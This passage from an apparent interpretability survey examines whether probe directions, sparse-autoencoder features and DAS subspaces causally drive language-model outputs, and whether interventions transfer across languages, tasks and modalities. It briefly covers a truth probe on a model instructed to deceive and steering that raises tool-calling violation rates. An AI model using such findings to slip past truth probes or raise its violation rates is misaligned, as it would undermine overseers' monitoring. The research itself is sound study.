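A probe's direction usually mixes many patterns of activity, and only some of them may affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated these patterns with a sparse autoencoder. Like the crosscoders used to compare checkpoints, it learns a dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them:

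h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. Most of the fᵢ are zero. If a probe has weights w, its score is approximately the sum of the terms fᵢ (w · dᵢ), so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to the score.

The study used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a dictionary of 16,384 features. The probe was the general truth direction, found with Bürger and colleagues' method. The model was instructed to deceive when judging factual statements as "True" or "False", and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

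Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One used the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 200 features in each ranking included only 22 in common, though this is more than the 2 or so expected by chance.

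They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting each feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activations. They counted how many of the model's answers flipped and measured the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
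| largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A smaller edit does not explain the fewer flips, because removing the probe-aligned features took away 13.9% of the activations' length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings. A feature's effect on the probe therefore poorly predicts its effect on the model.

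According to the abstract, removing features that were high in both rankings flipped up to 27% of answers, while removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6%. The 27% comes from removing 54 features. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% and 8.5% of answers flipped.

The results support a narrower claim than the general gap between probes and causes that the title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the probe had found a direction that affects behaviour. The method in the first row of the table weights each feature's alignment by how active the feature is. The 16 features it chose, without using the model's output, had almost the same effect as the whole direction. The method that failed ranked features by alignment alone,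 ignoring how active they are.

It is also unclear whether the flips reflect a loss of information about truth. In a test of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710, so most of its answers could only change to "False". The intervention changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that the features are causal. These changes affected 12% of the original "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers. Lowering the model's preference for "True" by the same amount on every statement could also produce this pattern. If the model lost information about truth, its answers to true and false statements should become more alike, which a count of flips does not measure. Swapping the features' values between a true and a false statement would test this more directly.

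### A swap that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues object that a swap can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use the swapped direction. Their example is a network that copies a number x from input to output through three hidden units, a, b and c:

a = x, b = 0, c = x, and output = 2b + c.

Unit a is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it. Unit b is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output but is zero on every input. Only c carries x to the output. Swapping the direction halfway between a and b, with x = −1 in the base and x = +1 in the source, changes the base activity from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output becomes 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as the source's, although c has not changed. The two inputs differ along the swapped direction only because of a, but the swap transfers part of that difference to b, which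 changes the output.

The same thing seems to happen in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to an unnamed person, and must supply the name "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 send information about the position of the repeated name to heads in layers 9 to 11, which copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, a block of non-attention units, lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

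| Activity swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| the whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, one direction has a much larger effect than the whole component that contains it. Most of this effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part, even though that part cannot influence the output by itself. The residual stream has no strictly disconnected part, so the researchers instead used the part that three of the name-copying heads do not use to direct their attention. There, the connected part produces nearly all of the effect. The direction found in the residual stream also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads are most sensitive.

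The MLP result held on test sentences with different names, places and templates from those used in the search, so overfitting does not explain it. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the component normally carries the information.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

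The three-unit network lends some support to the first point. The unit vector halfway between a and b is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), so the activity along it is x/√2 and the output's weight along it is 2/√2. Their product is x, the network's entire output, and the contributions from directions at right angles to this vector add up to zero. In these coordinates, the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction in this example depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in a real transformer, the same change of coordinates would have to mix activity from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream that bypasses it. They also find it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain two representations that cancel out.

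This reply is persuasive for the MLP in GPT-2, especially given the result with random weights. Swapping is still useful, because the checks in the table separate the two cases. Researchers can swap the whole component and repeat the swap without the disconnected part. They can also check whether the edit produces activity that is normally absent, such as the value of 1 in unit b. Swapping in the residual stream also helps, because every earlier component's contribution at a given token passes through it, so no parallel route can bypass the swap at that position.

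The two-unit network passes the second check. Swapping along the probe's direction (1, 1) makes the output match the source 97.7% of the time. Swapping h1 alone, without the disconnected part of that direction, works equally well.

### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the activity, so it assumes that each variable lies in a linear subspace. A network might store variables in a nonlinear form, which suggests replacing the rotation with a more flexible map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under a few conditions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, which makes the test meaningless. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be reached from every layer.

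The reason is similar to the argument about very powerful probes. If each input produces a distinct pattern of activity, a flexible enough map can work as a lookup table, identifying the input from the pattern and returning whatever value the algorithm assigns to its variable. After the swap, the map has to turn the edited values back into activations, and it can produce activations that make the network give the predicted answer, even though the map is then performing the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

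Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. When the task was to compare pairs, flexible maps gave almost perfect interchange accuracy in all three layers, without the decline in later layers that Geiger and colleagues had found. Accuracy exceeded 80% even in untrained networks. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy in untrained Pythia language models, which cannot do the task.

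One reply is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues make this point themselves and describe the map in the proof as an extreme form of overfitting. An overfitted map would fail on new examples, but they measured accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, so ordinary held-out testing did not expose the problem.

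Another reply is to allow only rotations, which works better in the experiments. In Pythia-410M, rotations approached perfect interchange accuracy only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own performance. A map with eight nonlinear layers had almost perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. Restricting the map is therefore useful, but it relies on an assumption about how the network stores information. If the network uses a variable in nonlinear form, a rotation may miss it, and we cannot tell from interchange accuracy alone how much flexibility to allow.

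A learned rotation can also create some of the effect itself. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks with 16 input values. Interchange accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because the search had more random structure to exploit. An interchange score therefore needs the same kind of baseline as a probe score, which researchers can get by repeating the search with the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. In Pythia-410M, subtracting this baseline would leave most of the trained model's score for a rotation, but almost none of it for the eight-layer map.

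## Testing whether two conditions use the same representation

When a decoder trained in one condition also works in another, this is evidence that the two conditions share a code. Evidence that the network uses the code comes from interventions that change its output. But both results are possible even if the network uses the code in only one of the conditions. To rule this out, researchers have to take an intervention from one condition and test whether it also changes the output in the other.

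### A network that switches between two units

In the two-unit network, h1 and h2 both equal z plus independent noise. If the output is the sign of h1 in condition A and the sign of h2 in condition B, the two conditions use different units. But the activity has the same distribution in both, so a probe trained in A is 99.8% accurate in B too, and CCGP is as high as it can be. The difference appears when h1 is copied from a source input with z = +1 into a base input with z = −1. The output is then positive 97.7% of the time in A but 2.3% of the time in B, which is exactly B's rate without the copying.

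The outcome depends on which direction the researcher swaps. If the direction lies at an angle θ from h1 towards h2, the output takes the source's sign with probability

Φ(2 cos 2θ + 2 sin 2θ) in A, and Φ(2 sin 2θ − 2 cos 2θ) in B.

| Direction swapped | Angle from h1 | Output follows source in A | Output follows source in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0° | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| most effective in A | 22.5° | 99.8% | 50% |
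| probe, (1, 1) | 45° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| most effective in B | 67.5° | 50% | 99.8% |
| average random direction | any | 50% | 50% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) would look for the most effective direction in A, which includes a little of h2 because the extra copy of z helps to average out noise. In B, that direction works no better than a random one. The probe's direction works equally well in both conditions because the swap changes both units. A researcher who tested only the probe's direction would wrongly conclude that the conditions use the same unit.

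### How to transfer an intervention

The full test takes six steps.

1. Using data from A alone, find the direction or subspace whose swap changes the output as predicted.
2. Freeze it.
3. In B, swap the activity in this subspace between pairs of inputs that both come from B.
4. Repeat step 3 with random subspaces of the same size.
5. Repeat step 3 with a subspace found in B, which shows how large an effect is possible there.
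6. Swap activity recorded in A into inputs from B.

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, combine steps 3 to 5 into one number, the recovery:

recovery = (A's subspace − random) / (B's own subspace − random).

Each term is the interchange accuracy in B. A recovery of 1 means A's subspace works as well as B's own, and 0 means it works no better than chance. In the switching network, recovery is (50 − 50) / (99.8 − 50) = 0.

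Intermediate values are harder to interpret. Suppose the switching network also had a thousand units that carry no information about z. A random direction would then barely affect h1 or h2, so the random score would fall to 2.3% and recovery would rise to 49%, even though the network still uses different units in the two conditions. The random subspaces therefore need to resemble real activity. Juan and colleagues draw theirs from the directions in which activity in B varies most. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) builds its control directions from combinations of real activations. It finds that directions learned on one task have some effect on another task, but far less than directions learned on that other task.

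Step 6 tests whether the values mean the same thing in both conditions. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) applies this idea to translation by copying activity from a prompt about one concept into a prompt with a different concept and different languages. If the model then produces the first concept's word in the second prompt's output language, the copied activity carries the concept separately from the language.

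### Four possible outcomes

Small changes to the two-unit network produce all four combinations of results. In the table, "intervention" means the swap in step 3, with both inputs from B.

| Decoder | Intervention | Example | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfers | transfers | both conditions read h1 | a shared code that both conditions use |
| transfers | fails | A reads h1 and B reads h2 | a shared code, without evidence of shared use |
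| fails | transfers | in B, both units carry −z and the readout reverses the sign of h1 | use of the same directions, with different values |
| fails | fails | only h1 carries z in A, and only h2 in B | no linear code in common |

The third row shows why step 6 is necessary. Swapping activity between two inputs from B works, but inserting activity recorded in A for z = +1 makes the network in B answer as if z were −1.

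If intervening on A's subspace fails in condition B, the failure is informative only if intervening on B's own subspace works. Even then, A's subspace may have been overfitted to the examples from A. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that DAS results fluctuated considerably on sentences with new vocabulary, whereas results from patching whole components stayed consistent. Researchers should therefore check that a learned subspace works on new words in its own condition before they attribute a failed transfer to the change of condition.

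*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports a failure of this kind for attention heads. The model needed the selected heads, probes could often read task information from them, and restoring a head's activity within the same prompt repaired the output. But moving the activity to another prompt had no effect, had the wrong effect, or did no better than controls. Positive controls in other settings showed that the intervention could work.

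### One subspace, different numbers

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) reports the third outcome in small transformers that learned arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages. The languages had no tokens in common but shared every layer of the network. For each language, the researchers averaged the final activations for each answer and found the eight directions along which these averages varied most.

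In models trained only on addition, removing one language's eight directions while the model worked in the other language reduced accuracy by 98.9 percentage points. Removing the corresponding directions of a separately trained model reduced it by 0.1 points, so both languages depended on the same part of the activity. But reading one language's answers through the other language's output tokens gave an accuracy of 1.1%, against 0.9% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two languages' activity for the same number was only 0.015.

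Addition allows this mismatch. If a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so a model could add perfectly while its code for 5 in one language matched its code for 10 in the other. Riemenschneider and Frank count 12,656 such relabellings. Training on subtraction as well rules out those that change zero, because a − a is always 0, and training the model to find the larger of two numbers rules out all of them.

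They then trained a linear classifier in one language, with the network frozen, and tested it in the other.

| Training tasks | Is the result 0? | Is the result 1? | Accuracy lost after removing the other language's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 50.2% | 50.2% | 98.9 points |
| addition and subtraction | 85.7% | 50.5% | 93.5 points |
| addition and larger number | 75.9% | 73.5% | 97.9 points |

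Erasure has almost the same effect in the first and last rows, so it cannot show whether the two languages represent each number in the same way. An erasure that transfers shows that both conditions depend on the same directions. Showing that they also assign the same values to those directions requires transferring a decoder or swapping activations between languages.

### Grammar across natural languages

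In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features shared across 23 languages. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and trained a probe for each combination of language and grammatical concept, such as number or tense. For each probe, they selected the 32 features that most affected its prediction. Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender.

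The researchers then removed every feature that was on the list for at least two languages, and the average accuracy of the Llama 3 probes fell to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages lowered it to 64%. A few features therefore account for most of the information the probes use. But the researchers measured how the ablation changed the probes' accuracy, not the model's output. They also removed features selected for their effect on those probes, so a large drop was expected. The result is strong evidence for a shared code but provides little evidence about whether the model uses it.

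In a second experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues fixed a single feature at a high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. One feature was often enough, although for some concepts it often was not. This shows that the same feature can affect the output in several languages. However, the researchers chose each feature by inspecting the multilingual set and tuned its strength for each concept and language, so they did not test whether a feature and strength chosen in one language would work in another. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had no comparable effect on what the model wrote.

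In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used DAS to find one direction in one language, then tested it in other languages without changing it. They covered 15 languages, four models and three constructions, including subject–verb agreement. For example, a direction learned from English "is" and "are" should switch the model between "è" and "sono" in Italian. The directions changed the output significantly more in other languages than in two controls, one with unrelated words as the answers and one with a different construction. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, and it remained above the controls even between languages with different scripts.

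The sentences came from matched templates, so the directions might have captured word-for-word translation. Boguraev and colleagues reply that the directions also worked with answers that were not in the training templates, and that translation alone would not predict stronger transfer between languages with similar grammars. The second argument is weaker, because languages with similar grammars also tended to share more of the tokenizer's vocabulary and more words of common origin.

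Steering directions can transfer just as unevenly. *PRISM* (2026) used one language to estimate a direction that raises or lowers how often tool-calling models commit violations, then tested that direction in four other languages.

| Model and effect | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, raising the rate | +59.4 points | +63.7 points |
| Llama, raising the rate | +24.3 points | +13.8 points |
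| Llama, lowering the rate | −44.4 points | −20.0 points |

The averages combine very different results. In Qwen, the English direction raised the rate in Spanish by only 20 points. In Llama, Hindi's own direction lowered the Hindi rate by 39.6 points, while directions from other languages lowered it by 5.4 points.

Cross-language tests also have to check which language the model answers in after the intervention. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines edits that remove language information from a model's activity to improve its reasoning. Such an edit can raise the number of correct answers just by making the model reply in English or Chinese. The study therefore counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the problem. The edit that gave the highest accuracy did worse by that measure.

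### Attention heads reused in another task

Researchers can also compare components instead of directions. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, which the previous section described, the model has to name the person who receives an object. In the second, the prompt describes three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most, 25 (78%) were the same in both tasks.

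The overlap includes "mover" heads, which copy a word from the prompt into the answer. In the name task, "inhibition" heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. The inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they attend to all the colours at once. Replacing their activity there slightly improved the result. A component that is useful in one task can therefore be active in another without being useful there.

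The model always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues made three inhibition heads attend to the two wrong colours, along with a "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of any word it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. However, the researchers had to know the answers, and the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by directly lowering the wrong colours' scores. The mover heads' response to the inhibition heads is better evidence for a common mechanism, because their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, as expected from the name task.

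Most tasks show much less transfer. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) transplanted activity between every ordered pair of eight tasks that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Only 7 of the 56 pairs had a transfer rate of at least 50%. Activity from procedural tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, transferred to tasks about meaning 2% of the time on average, and the reverse rate was 3%. Transfer could also be one-sided. Activity from the capitals task always changed the output of a number-doubling task, but the reverse never happened.

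### Numbers in text and images

Juan and colleagues ran the most complete version of the test, on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that reads both text and images. The model added or subtracted numbers given either as text or as a picture of the same text, for a total of four conditions. They used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace for each condition at layer 43 of 48. Swapping a condition's own subspace produced the complete predicted answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

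| Transfer | Mean recovery |
|---|---|
| addition to subtraction or the reverse, same input type | 77.3% |
| text to images or the reverse, same operation | 53.2% |
| the same, after fitting a rotation | 71.8% |
| the same, after fitting a rotation and one scale factor | 91.4% |

The researchers conclude that numbers from text and numbers from images lie along different directions but in the same arrangement. The flexibility of the map does not explain this result, because random rotations failed and the researchers measured recovery on expressions they had not used to fit the map.

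The 91.4% score depends on a rotation fitted to data from both conditions, so it does not show that text and images share a code. As with aligned probes at different checkpoints, only the score without alignment (53.2%) describes what a fixed later layer could use directly. The switching network shows that even a recovery of about half is possible without a common unit.

### The shared part may be only the last step

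Activity in two conditions with the same possible answers has to converge somewhere before the output, because the readout uses the same weights for each token in both. An intervention close to the readout can therefore transfer between the conditions even if they have nothing else in common. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports that activity for different kinds of task occupies separate subspaces in the middle layers, but not in the last layers, where a common prediction signal dominates. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, the pairs of tasks with high transfer also had similar output formats.

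Juan and colleagues tested for this by removing from each 22-dimensional subspace the nine dimensions that distinguish the ten digits in the readout. The share of swaps that produced the predicted answer then fell to 0.8% or less. Nearly all the immediate effect of the swaps therefore depended on the dimensions used to write the next digit, and the recovery figures in the table may mostly describe that output step.

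The other 13 directions affected the output one token later. For example, when the researchers gave the model the digit directions for 52 and the remaining directions for 57, it still wrote 5 first but then usually wrote 7. Across such pairs, the model produced the number in the remaining directions 69.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% when those directions came from an unrelated number. Juan and colleagues describe this as an abstract number held in memory, but a plan for the second digit would explain the result equally well. Their main experiments also swap these 13 directions only within a condition and compare them across conditions by their geometry. A further experiment could test whether the directions found in text also control the second digit in images.

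When a model writes out its reasoning, there is another way to separate effects on the next word from effects on the decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a swap greatly changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

The best protection is to choose conditions whose answers have no tokens in common. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) uses numbers modulo 16 and the letters a to p. The researchers record how the activity for the number 3 differs between "predecessor" and "successor" prompts, then add that difference to the activity for the letter i in a "successor" prompt. If the difference carries the operation, the answer should change from j to h. Copying the numerical answers 2 or 4 could not produce this result.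 The transfer from successor to predecessor passed the study's controls. The language experiments by Boguraev and colleagues are partly protected in the same way because "are" and "sono" are different tokens, but the readout could still have a plural direction common to both.

### Different mechanisms in one subspace

Even if intervening on an early subspace works in both conditions, the subspace may receive its information from different components in each condition, or pass it to different ones. In the switching network, swapping values along the probe's direction changes the output through h1 in A and through h2 in B. The same problem can arise in a transformer's residual stream.

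Kumon and Yanaka raise this objection to an earlier study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), which trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others. Filler-gap constructions are sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of "liked". Kumon and Yanaka patched individual attention heads and MLPs in seven such constructions. In Pythia-1B, the same three middle-layer heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried the information to the end of the sentence across constructions. This is more direct evidence of a common mechanism than finding a common direction.

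They found no such agreement for words like "any", which need a suitable context such as a negation or a question. The most important heads and MLPs differed across eight of these contexts, as did the depth at which the information reached the end of the sentence. Before concluding that two conditions share a mechanism, researchers therefore need to repeat the swap on the components that write to the subspace and those that read from it.
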